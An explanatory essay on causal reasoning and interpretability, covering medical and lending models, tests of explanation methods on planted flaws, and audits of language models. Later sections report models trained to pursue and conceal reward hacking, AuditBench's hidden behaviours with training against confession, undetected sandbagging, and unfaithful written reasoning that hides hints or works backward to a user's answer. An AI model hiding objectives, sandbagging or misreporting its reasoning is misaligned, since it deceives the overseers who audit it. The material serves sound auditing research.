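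*Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) points out that the hospital should have asked what would happen if doctors sent this patient home instead of admitting her as usual. In Pearl's notation, the hospital needs P(death | asthma, do(home)), but the model estimates P(death | asthma). The records may not contain the answer. If doctors admitted every asthmatic, the data include no asthmatics who went home, and the hospital has to rely on evidence from elsewhere or on what doctors know about the disease.

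One can also edit the model. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes deleting the effect of asthma from a similar model, so that asthmatics get an average risk, but acknowledges that their real risk may be higher. With the invented figures, the edited model would estimate an asthmatic's risk at about 11%, less than half her risk at home. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* objects to such edits because the model still estimates the wrong quantity. The objection is fair, since editing removes only the patterns that someone finds odd, and the estimates for everyone else still assume the usual care.

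The readable model helped people notice the rule, but they couldn't tell from it whether asthma itself or doctors' care protects people. The team learned the answer from physicians.

### Deciding which dependencies to remove

A developer who finds such a pattern has to decide whether the model should stop using it. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Causality Is Key to Understand and Balance Multiple Goals in Trustworthy ML*, argue that this takes causal assumptions when a model has to meet several goals at once. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution* (2026), a second position paper by the same group, develops the argument by restating each goal as a demand that something stay the same:

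- Fairness requires predictions to stay the same when a protected attribute, such as age, changes.
- Robustness requires performance to hold up when the environment changes.
- Privacy requires the trained model to stay nearly the same when one person's data enter or leave the training set.

Accuracy is in tension with the other goals, because a model can become more accurate by using any correlation that helps it predict. A developer who has only one of these goals may need only statistics. For example, she can force predictions to be independent of age on a fixed dataset without a causal model. To meet several goals at once, she has to know which correlations reflect something stable and legitimate, and in general she can't learn this from the records alone.

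The 2026 paper illustrates this with simulated data on 6,000 patients from three hospitals. The task is to predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days of discharge.

| Causal path | Interpretation | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Age → lab results → readmission | Legitimate medical effect | Keep it |
| Age → insurance type → readmission | Unfair effect through a proxy for age | Remove it |
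| Age → readmission | Unfair direct effect | Remove it |
| Hospital → readmission | Real differences in policy | Keep it |
| Hospital → image artefacts | Artefacts reveal the hospital but don't affect readmission | Ignore the artefacts |

Binkyte and colleagues compared five models. The first used age, lab results, insurance and artefacts without any correction. It was reasonably accurate, but the worst of the five on fairness, robustness and privacy.

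The second added random noise to every feature to protect privacy. This reduced accuracy considerably, and an attacker could still partly infer a patient's insurance type, because lab results and insurance both depend on age.

The third model left out age and penalised any difference between the average predictions for the two age groups. It nearly stopped using insurance. But the penalty applied to the legitimate path through lab results as well as the unfair one through insurance, so it weakened both, and the model relied more on the artefacts.

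The fourth model used partial causal knowledge. Its developers knew that insurance was a proxy for age and that artefacts varied between hospitals, so they trained it on extra simulated hospitals and on patients with altered insurance. The fifth model was based on the full causal diagram and used only lab results and hospital. It came first on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability, while the fourth did best at a hospital left out of training.

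The example makes the logic clear, but it is weak evidence that the method works in practice. Binkyte and colleagues wrote the simulation's equations and gave the fifth model the correct diagram. They measured explainability by how much of a model's output came from the approved features, so a model with only those features was bound to get a perfect score. The fifth model was also the most accurate, presumably because only it received the hospital's identity directly. Dropping insurance can't by itself improve the best possible predictions, since insurance affects readmission in the simulation. Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and call the simulation a proof of concept.

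A causal diagram also can't determine which paths are fair. *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems* (Ganguly, Fazlija and colleagues, 2023) includes a diagram of university admissions in which race affects the outcome partly through applicants' choice of department. Two people could accept every arrow and still disagree about whether the university should correct for that effect. The 2026 paper acknowledges that some conflicts are about values, and expresses the hope that causal diagrams will at least make these choices explicit.

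### Whether a robust system must have learned about causes

So far, people have supplied the causal knowledge. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that a system that adapts well enough to distribution shifts must have learned such knowledge itself, however its developers trained it.

Their agent observes some facts about its environment and makes a decision, which earns it a score called utility. A shift is an intervention on the environment, such as making everyone lose their job, or a random mixture of interventions. The agent's *regret* is the gap between its expected utility and the best it could have achieved. Suppose its regret stays below some amount δ after every such shift. Then:

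- If δ is zero, the agent's decisions across all the shifts determine the causal diagram, and the probabilities that go with it, for every variable that influences the utility.
- If δ is small, they determine an approximate version. The errors grow in proportion to δ, and weak causal links may be missing.

Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to choose decisions with low regret.

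The proof works by finding the mixtures at which the agent's decision changes. For example, a lender gains 1 from a borrower who repays, loses 4 from one who defaults, and cannot tell applicants apart. It should lend whenever the chance of repayment is above 80%. The lender is then told that a share q of applicants will lose their jobs and that the rest are certain to repay. If b is the chance that someone who loses her job repays, the overall chance of repayment is qb + (1 − q). If the lender stops lending once q passes 0.4, then 0.4b + 0.6 = 0.8, so b is 50%. An observer can therefore learn how losing a job affects repayment just by watching when the lender stops lending.

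The theorem assumes that the best decision depends on the state of the environment, and that the agent's decision doesn't influence the environment in ways that affect its utility. The agent must also do well under interventions on all the relevant variables, including ones it can't observe. The result holds only for "almost all" environments, which excludes finely balanced cases where a cause makes no difference to expected utility. The agent may know which shift has occurred, but the result also covers agents that have to work this out, because their task is harder.

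Sending a pneumonia patient home affects whether she survives, so the proof does not cover that decision. Richens and Everitt expect it could be extended to such cases. In their own medical example, a doctor who assesses patients' risk moves to a ward where everyone has had an unfamiliar treatment. To keep assessing risk well without trial and error, she must know roughly how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

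The theorem is more useful as a reason for caution than as a reason for trust. If causal relationships can't be inferred from a model's training data, no training method can make the model robust to every shift of this kind. But to conclude from the theorem that a particular model has learned the causes, someone must first know that it performs well under an enormous range of shifts, which would already be an excellent reason to trust it.

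### Advice to a refused applicant

Causal knowledge also matters when a lender tells people how to get a different decision. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose income plus twice their savings is at least 80, with all sums in thousands. An applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 12 scores 64, so the lender refuses her. Suppose also that everyone puts aside 30% of their income as savings.

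| If her income rises and | Income needed | Savings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| her savings stay at 12 | 56 | 12 | 80 |
| her savings follow her income | 50 | 15 | 80 |

On the first assumption she needs a rise of 16, and on the second a rise of 10. Both figures are correct about the lender's rule, but they depend on different assumptions about what would happen in her life. A lender who gives her the first figure may discourage her from trying for something she could achieve.

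*Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) gives a typical counterfactual explanation, in which a refused applicant learns that an income above $15,000 would have got them the loan. The explanation leaves out how raising their income might change the applicant's other circumstances, so it can be too optimistic. For example, if a lender gives points for years in the same job, an applicant who changes employer for a higher salary may lose as many points as she gains.

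The correlation between income and savings isn't enough to choose between the two figures. If the correlation existed only because rich families give their children both good jobs and savings, a pay rise would leave her savings at 12 and she would need the full 16.

She could also borrow 8 from her brother and put it in her savings account. Her score would reach 80 and the lender would approve the loan, but she would be no more able to repay it and would also owe her brother. This is the pneumonia mistake in reverse. The change causes the approval she wants without causing the repayment that approval is supposed to predict. A lender that wants its advice to produce better borrowers has to know what causes repayment as well as what causes approval.

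### Which models can answer such questions

Anyone who can run the lender's model can enter an income of 56 and savings of 12 and see the decision. It is harder to know what the model would have decided if the applicant's income had been higher and everything that depends on income had changed too. In *From Black-box to Causal-box*, Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim (2025) show for which models this second kind of question can be answered from ordinary records. They call a class of models *causally interpretable* for a question if any two models in the class that agree on the observed data also give the same answer to that question.

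Hwang and colleagues' main example is a model that rates whether faces look attractive. It uses two features, a smile and high cheekbones, and gives a positive rating if the face has at least one of them. Smiling tends to raise the cheekbones. If a smiling man with high cheekbones hadn't smiled, the model would still have rated him attractive only if his cheekbones had still looked high. Hwang and colleagues give two sets of equations that produce exactly the same data about faces, so the data can't be used to determine which set is right. The chance that the man would still have been rated attractive is 30% under one set and 50% under the other.

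Their theorem states when this problem goes away. Let W be the features that the question changes, and T the features that the model uses. The class is causally interpretable for the question if and only if

T ⊆ W ∪ ND(W)

where ND(W) contains the features that W does not affect, directly or indirectly. In other words, the model must not use anything that would change as a *result* of the change in question, unless the question itself sets its value. A model that reads the raw image never qualifies, because every feature of a face affects the pixels.

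The lender's model uses savings, which depend on income, so it fails the test for "What if my income had been higher?" It passes for "What if my income had been 50 and my savings 15?", because that question sets both. The answer of 10 in the example also required assuming that savings are always exactly 0.3 of income. Real people with the same income have different savings, and records of many people don't show how one person's savings would have changed.

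The lender could make its model pass by leaving out savings, but would then lose information about who repays. Hwang and colleagues prove that this trade-off is general. Adding features to a model never makes new questions answerable, and may make some unanswerable. For any list of questions, there is a single largest set of features that keeps them all answerable. To find it, a developer needs to know only what the changed features affect, which is much less than a complete causal diagram.

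Hwang and colleagues tested this on 60,000 artificial images of coloured digits, some with a bar at the top. The digit influenced whether an image had a bar. A model that used the digit, colour and bar was the most accurate, but estimates of how its predictions would respond to a different digit were badly wrong. A model that used only the digit and colour was less accurate, but the estimates were right. They also applied the method to photos of celebrities, but nobody knows how those faces would have differed, so that experiment can't show whether the estimates are right.

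It would be strange for the lender to ignore savings just to answer one question. It could instead tell the applicant its rule, since she probably knows better than the lender how much of a pay rise she would save.

### Trusting the diagram

One objection is that relying on causal models moves trust from the AI model to a causal diagram, which data can't fully confirm. The same correlation between income and savings can arise because income affects savings, savings affect income, or family wealth affects both. A wrong diagram can make developers remove the wrong dependencies, a risk acknowledged in the 2026 position paper. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) points out that causal methods are hard to validate because nobody has data on what would have happened otherwise.

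Some of a diagram's assumptions can be tested. The diagram in the readmission example assumes that image artefacts and readmission are related only because both depend on the hospital, so artefacts should not predict readmission among patients at the same hospital. If they do, the diagram is wrong. Passing the test is less conclusive, because other diagrams have the same implication. For example, a diagram in which lab results affect age, rather than the reverse, could fit the same correlations. People reject it because of what they know about ageing. Researchers can test other arrows through experiments or by studying natural changes. The lender, for instance, could check whether savings rose among customers whose employer raised everyone's pay.

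People who use a model without a causal diagram also rely on causal assumptions. A hospital that sends asthmatics home because of their low predicted risk is assuming that they would do as well at home as in intensive care. Nobody had to defend that assumption because it was never written down. If someone had drawn a diagram with arrows from asthma to treatment and from treatment to survival, any doctor on the ward could have pointed out the problem.

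This is a good argument for drawing the diagram, but the assumptions in it may still be false. Whether trust in the resulting decisions is justified depends on the evidence for the most important arrows, and on how wrong the decisions would be if those arrows were mistaken. A mistake about savings changes the advice to the refused applicant from 10 to 16, while a mistake about treatment could be fatal for an asthmatic patient.

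### What patients and applicants can see

A causal model of the world can improve decisions without making them more transparent to the people they affect. In the readmission example, the fifth model treats older patients more fairly, but a patient cannot notice this or predict her own score unless the hospital tells her how the model works. Similarly, a robust agent of the kind Richens and Everitt describe may have learned a causal model that nobody has extracted.

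Advice to applicants is the exception, because its purpose is to let someone predict a decision. An applicant who is told "You need 10 more, if you save your usual share" can predict what the lender will do in a situation she can bring about. This is behavioural transparency, but only for one person and one kind of change, and only while the lender keeps its rule. It also depends on her receiving the advice, and whether the lender owes her any explanation is a legal question.

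## Tests of explanation methods on models with known flaws

An explanation of an opaque model can look convincing and still be wrong, and usually nobody knows the right explanation. Researchers can deliberately give a model a flaw so that they know what an explanation should reveal. For example, a bank could train a copy of its loan network to refuse everyone who lives on one particular street, give the copy to an analyst who doesn't know about the street, and see whether her methods lead her to it.

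If she finds the street, that is better evidence for her methods than a plausible-looking explanation, because she could have failed. The bank should also give her some sound copies of the network, since a method that flags nine out of ten flawed copies and eight out of ten sound ones barely distinguishes the two. It should also check how well she does without her methods, since she might have found the street just by entering a few hundred addresses.

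### Early tests on images

Many explanations of image classifiers are *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to the decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroys everything it has learned, and checked whether the maps changed. Maps from two popular methods, guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM, stayed almost the same and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using a trained model. Some other methods passed the test, including plain gradients, which measure how a small change to each pixel would affect the output.

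*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes the checks depends on the images used. Its tests used pictures of two objects and networks trained to recognise only one of them. Guided backpropagation, which had failed earlier checks, passed these because its maps highlighted the object that determined the answer and looked different from the maps of a random network. In a picture of a single object, a correct map can look like a mere outline, which presumably explains some of the earlier failures.

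Random weights are an extreme flaw, and anyone could detect them from the network's useless answers. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) introduced a subtler flaw in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They pasted a hospital's tag onto the hand X-rays in one of five age groups, "pre-puberty", so that a network could learn to recognise the tag instead of the bones. To check whether it had, they added the tag to other X-rays, and counted the network as flawed only if this switched more than 85% of its answers to "pre-puberty". Through this intervention, they knew what the network relied on before they tried to explain it.

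Saliency maps highlighted the tag on tagged X-rays. But an engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at untagged X-rays, whose maps did not reveal the flaw. The maps also tended to highlight the tag when the network did not rely on it. When the planted cue was a blurred background, the maps did not reveal the flaw even to someone who knew what to look for.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). People who had not been warned about false cues gave the flawed classifier a median of 4 if they saw only its predictions, and 3 if they also saw any of three kinds of explanation, so the explanations made them somewhat warier but did not lead them to reject it. Among people who had been warned, the median fell to 2 with only one method, which measures how much a network depends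 on a concept the user names. An earlier study, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, 2020), similarly found that people failed to identify defective models from saliency maps and relied mostly on the models' predictions.

These methods seem better at confirming a suspected flaw than at finding an unsuspected one. Developers can also deliberately make post-hoc explanations misleading, which is another reason to test a method on flaws that someone else has planted.

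### A blind audit of a model with a hidden objective

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues applied the same idea to a language model. They trained it to pursue *reward hacking*, or getting high ratings by exploiting flaws in how training scores its answers, and then trained it to conceal this objective. Teams who did not know the objective used auditing tools to look for it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found it.

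This is good evidence that people can find a hidden objective in a model trained to conceal it. But the number of successful teams doesn't show which tools were responsible for their success. Once a team knows the answer, it can't repeat the audit with one tool removed.

In a later online exchange, Marks said that techniques based on sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a combination of features, had at first looked like the best available for this audit. Semantic search, which finds passages by their meaning, then turned out to be a good alternative. Marks concluded that it is easier to understand a model's training data without interpretability methods than he had thought.

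Searching training data relies on what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, and a company could allow it without letting auditors see any weights. It differs from both behavioural testing and analysis of the mechanism, and it can help only if the data contain readable traces of the flaw.

### AuditBench

Trenton Bricken and colleagues later replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can repeat the same audit as often as researchers like. Sheshadri and colleagues extended this to many models. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example:

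- One gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, an AI company, and behaves normally with everyone else.
- One subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy.
- One "solves" impossible programming problems by writing in the answers to the test cases.
- One becomes drastically more peppy as a conversation goes on.

Sheshadri and colleagues trained four models for each behaviour, using two ways to teach it and two ways to train the model not to confess. They taught the behaviour through either 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it, or 40,000 invented documents about testers who had observed it. The weaker training against confessing then showed the model good answers to questions that had made it confess, and the stronger version also penalised the confessions.

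The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if another language model judged any of them correct. With each tool, the investigator made 16 attempts at each of the 56 models, or 896 per tool.

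Some of the tools use only the model's inputs and outputs. *Prefilling* forces the target to start its reply with chosen words. *User sampling* makes it write the user's next message instead of its own reply. *Text completion* gives it plain text to continue, without chat formatting. These tools require more control than an ordinary chat window offers, but not access to the activations.

| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
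|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same, with a second model writing many varied prompts: | |
| – text completion | 58.0% |
| – user sampling | 53.2% |
| – prefilling | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The agent needed no extra tool to detect some behaviours. For example, a model that flatters everyone does so in ordinary conversation, even if it never admits to it.

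The best tool, text completion with varied prompts, owed much of its success to how the models had learned their behaviours. It found the behaviour in more than 80% of attempts on models trained on documents, but in only about 31% of attempts on models trained on conversations, a figure inferred from its overall rate of 58%. The higher rate is perhaps unsurprising, since a model trained on documents about its own bad behaviour will tend to write more of them.

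### Whether internal tools helped

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested five tools that use the target's activations. Two steered the target, one towards honesty and the other towards confessing. A third used a sparse autoencoder. The fourth was the *logit lens*, which shows the words a model would predict from an intermediate layer's activations. The fifth was an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to describe activations in words. The next table compares the average success rate of these five tools with that of chat alone.

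| Behaviour taught through | Training against confession | Effect of internal tools, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 |
| Conversations | Weaker | +0.9 |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 |

Over all 56 models, these effects cancel out almost exactly, because steering towards honesty did enough harm to offset a modest average benefit from the other four methods. Judging by the figures, those four averaged about 39%, against 35.5% for chat alone. Activation oracles and steering towards confession did best, while sparse autoencoders and the logit lens made little difference.

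Internal tools sometimes helped the agent find a flaw it had missed. One model argued against regulation of AI when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the agent found this in one of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded in eight, because it saw features related to AI governance and criticism of government and then asked about AI policy. With an activation oracle it succeeded in 14. But it succeeded in 15 with either of two behavioural methods, prefilling or text completion, when a second model wrote the prompts, so finding this flaw did not require internal tools. No internal tool helped with the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers. User sampling exposed that flaw, because the model kept inventing users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

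The comparison is somewhat unfair to internal tools. Behavioural tools beat plain chat only when a second model wrote varied prompts for them, while the autoencoder, the logit lens and the oracle read activations from 50 generic prompts. A bias that appears only with Anthropic's researchers may not show up in the activations if no prompt mentions Anthropic. AuditBench therefore gives good evidence that varied prompts help, but weaker evidence that internal access doesn't help.

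It also provides little evidence about false alarms, because the agent knew that each model had a planted behaviour and was not penalised for nine wrong guesses if the tenth was right. If an auditor gave a bank ten suspicions about every model, and one of the ten was correct for a third of the models, her work would give the bank little reason to trust the models in which she hadn't found a flaw.

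### Why a good tool may not help an investigator

Some tools produced relevant evidence when researchers tested them alone but did not help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and suggest three reasons for it.

Agents often used the tools badly or not at all. In two thirds of the attempts where text completion was available, the agent never used it. Agents with access to prefilling often made the target begin with words it would probably have chosen anyway.

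Misleading evidence also drew agents away from methods that worked. A target steered towards honesty often claimed to have faults it didn't have, and the agent then investigated them. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to follow up problems the summaries had suggested. With the summaries, agents identified the flaw in the model that defers to users in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17 with chat alone, but they identified the flaw in the model that withholds information to protect animals in only 37, down from 60.

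Finally, agents failed to turn good evidence into the right hypothesis. For the model that cheats on programming tests, the autoencoder found a feature about input and output formats in competitive programming. The agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code and never checked whether the model wrote the test answers into its code. Someone who already knew about the flaw would see the connection at once, so testing a tool on its own can make it look more useful than it is.

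Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that more capable agents may close some of this gap. A human expert might also have done better with the same features. But people who audit real models will face the same difficulty, because they won't know the answer either.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders because single neurons are often hard to interpret. According to the *superposition hypothesis*, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a pattern across many neurons. Suppose a loan network has only two units for three features:

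| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Has made late payments | 1 | 0 |
| Is self-employed | 0 | 1 |
| Rents a home | −1 | −1 |

The patterns add together, so a self-employed applicant who rents produces (−1, 0). Neither unit stands for a single feature, but someone who knows the three patterns can work out which features are present. This works only if few features occur together, because an applicant with all three produces (0, 0), the same as an applicant with none.

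In a real network nobody knows the patterns, so the autoencoder has to learn them. It approximates the activations x as

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

where each dⱼ is the pattern for one feature, and zⱼ is how strongly that feature is active. Training rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding x accurately while keeping most of the z values at zero. People, or language models, then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

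Nobody has to specify which concepts the autoencoder should look for. This made the method exciting for safety, since it might reveal a flaw that no one had thought of. But even if the autoencoder accurately rebuilds the network's activations, the patterns it finds may not be the ones the network uses.

### The comparison with simpler detectors

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested whether sparse autoencoders would help with the practical task of detecting harmful requests. They used about 4,000 prompts to train detectors that read the activations of Google's Gemma 2 9B. Some of the harmful prompts contained *jailbreaks*, tricks that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. The final test measured how the detectors handled a distribution shift, using new kinds of jailbreak and harmless requests that looked harmful,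 such as asking for synonyms of words in a dangerous text.

The simple detector was a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the activations. On the final test, it rated a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 99.9% of the time. Detectors that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. Those that used around 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the final test. Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought a detector that relied on a few meaningful concepts would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

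The autoencoder also lost some of the relevant information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the rebuilt activations instead of the originals, its score on the final test fell by 0.04 to 0.05.

Sparse autoencoders did help Smith and colleagues find a fault in their data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because the harmful examples were all instructions and only the harmless ones included questions. They removed such patterns before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probes too. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods were similarly good at spotting such patterns. They also found no way of adding autoencoders to other detectors that consistently beat those detectors alone. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*,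 they say that promising results for autoencoders disappeared whenever they tried hard to find a strong alternative.

The DeepMind team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, while keeping them as one tool among others.

Marks objected that the test didn't support the conclusion drawn from it, because even if an autoencoder split activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, a detector that used only a few of those concepts might do no better than one that used everything. He also argued that a linear probe is not really an interpretability method if people use it only as a detector and never examine what it has learned. On that view, the result counts against the need for interpretability in general, not only against autoencoders.

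The DeepMind side replied that harmful intent is an important concept, and that such a large gap suggests the autoencoders had failed to find it. The team had also based its decision on several failed applications, and finding uses for autoencoders should not be so hard if they were as good as people had hoped.

Marks seems right about what this one experiment can prove, but the reply is a good answer to the practical question of what to work on. Still, a linear probe needs labelled examples. Smith and colleagues had thousands, but an auditor looking for an unknown flaw has none, so the probe's success doesn't help her much.

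Marks attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding unexpected problems. He thinks most of it comes from cases where people know the problem but can't collect data that isolate it. For example, a model that reports what it thinks is correct is hard to distinguish from one that reports what the user thinks is correct if the two answers always agree in the available data. In earlier work, he and colleagues used features to stop a classifier from relying on gender, without any examples labelled by gender. But deleting gendered words later proved effective too. Another participant doubted that such problems would be common if people put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

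### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, revived the idea of randomising part of the system. They first tested autoencoders on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, three of four leading types of autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Yet all four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. The features they recovered were almost all among the most common. This is a bad sign for audits, because a dangerous feature may rarely appear.

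No such list of true features exists for a real language model. Korznikov and colleagues therefore compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they fixed some parts at random values, or kept them close to random values, and trained the rest.

| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| How well the features rebuild the activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How well people's or models' labels fit the features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
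| How well a few features detect a concept | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| How well changing features edits the model's answers | 0.73 | 0.72 |

If partly random features score nearly as well on these measures, a good score is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the concepts the model uses. The last row matters most for causal claims because it concerns interventions.

These versions could learn more than the word "random" suggests, though. In one of them, each pattern only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A pattern could meet that limit and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a meaningful direction at right angles to its starting point. So the results are strong evidence against the usual measures, but they don't prove that trained autoencoders find nothing real.

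### Whether planted flaws resemble real ones

The planted hospital tag is fairly realistic. Adebayo and colleagues cite a network for detecting hip fractures that had learned to rely on the type of scanner, though nobody had trained it to. Researchers have far fewer unplanted examples of hidden objectives in language models to compare their planted versions with.

Some differences between planted and natural flaws probably make the planted ones easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues instilled each behaviour through a short, narrow round of extra training, and they cite evidence that such training changes a small and readable part of a model's activations. A flaw that developed gradually throughout training might be more diffuse. Their models also played a fictional AI called PRISM-4, and most of the 14 behaviours are habits rather than objectives that a model would pursue in various ways.

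Other differences could make planted flaws harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models specifically not to confess, whereas a model that acquired a flaw by accident might admit to it when asked. They say that nobody knows which kind of training best matches the difficulty of auditing future models, and they recommend testing tools on many kinds. Their results support this advice, since the internal tools that helped with document-trained models hindered audits when the training against confession was stronger.

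If planted flaws are generally easier to find than real ones, a tool that misses planted flaws is unlikely to find real ones, but a tool that finds them may still miss real ones. The disappointing results for sparse autoencoders would then be more informative than the successes in the hidden-objective audit.

AuditBench is also limited to flaws that show up in behaviour. Before the audits began, Sheshadri and colleagues confirmed that every model displayed its behaviour in suitable scenarios, so a tester with the right prompts could always have found it. Internal access should matter more when a model behaves well throughout testing. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 audit by Jordan Taylor and colleagues in which auditors with access only to inputs and outputs could not identify models that *sandbag*, or deliberately underperform on tests. This result is a reason to develop better internal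 methods, but it doesn't show that current ones work. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues consider it unclear whether current methods are sufficient for the serious failures that behavioural methods handle badly.

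## Whether a model's written reasoning shows how it works

Before they answer, many language models write out a page or more of reasoning in ordinary English. This *written reasoning*, also called chain of thought, seems to provide transparency without any extra work, because anyone can read it. A loan officer might read "Two late payments, but both over five years ago" and feel that she is watching the model decide.

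A model writes out its reasoning the same way it writes a poem or a recipe, and it learned to do so largely from text that people wrote. The written reasoning can read like an account of a decision and have little to do with the calculation behind that decision.

The network also reads back what it has written before it adds the next word, so earlier steps can affect later ones. As Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026), Lanham and colleagues tested this by cutting short the reasoning of Claude models or inserting mistakes into it. The answers depended on the text much more for some tasks than for others. If an inserted mistake changes the answer, the text is part of the mechanism, but it still doesn't show how the network gets from one sentence to the next.

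### Adding 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers without writing anything down. By intervening on the model's activations, researchers found two parallel paths. For 36 + 59, one path estimates that the answer is somewhere near 92. The other works out that the last digit is 5, because 6 + 9 ends in 5, and combining the two results gives 95.

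When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They found no such procedure inside the model. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, but had to develop its own way of adding because no text shows how to add inside a neural network.

The explanation is unfaithful, but it is a sound argument that the answer is 95, and anyone can check it. So written steps can justify an answer without describing how the model reached it. A loan officer can use such steps to check one total, but not to predict how the model will do on sums that nobody checks. If she believed that the model carries digits, she might expect it to handle very long numbers, but a method that combines a rough estimate with a last digit could easily get the middle digits wrong.

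The researchers also looked at reasoning the model wrote before answering, rather than afterward as in this example. When asked for the square root of 0.64, the model wrote that it would use the square root of 64, and its activations contained features for that step. When asked for the cosine of 23,423, it claimed to have used a calculator, though it had none, and the researchers saw no sign of a calculation.

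In another version of the cosine problem, the model had to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user said they had got a final answer of 4. The model reasoned backwards from this and wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model's written working changed to reach the new number. On the square root problem, the model reached the right answer whatever the user suggested.

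Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so the model could have done a calculation that the method missed. Changing the suggestion in the question gives better evidence because that test doesn't depend on the method. Anyone who can send the model two versions of a question can repeat it.

### Counting how often the reasoning mentions a hint

Researchers have turned the same idea into a standard experiment:

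1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to one of the answers, such as a remark that an expert favours C.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

Adding the hint is an intervention on the input, so a switch is good evidence that the hint mattered, and nobody has to look inside the model. (If the model picks its words at random, some switches will be accidents.)

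Chen and colleagues ran the experiment in 2025 with six kinds of hint and two models. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left the hint out tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length does not indicate that a model has disclosed what influenced its answer. When further training rewarded a model for exploiting hints, it used them more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

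Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, including several released between late 2025 and early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint. The rate at which they acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did.

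These rates affect how much a reader can conclude when the reasoning mentions no hint. In Young's experiment, hints changed the answer in 10,276 of about 35,900 hinted runs, or 29%. The last column gives the chance that a hint swayed the model when its reasoning mentions none, assuming that the model is swayed that often and mentions only hints that swayed it.

| Model | Acknowledges hints that swayed it | Chance of a hidden influence |
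|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39% | 20% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 4% |

Reading the reasoning and finding nothing lowers the chance only from 29% to between 20% and 23% for the first three models, but it is quite informative for the last.

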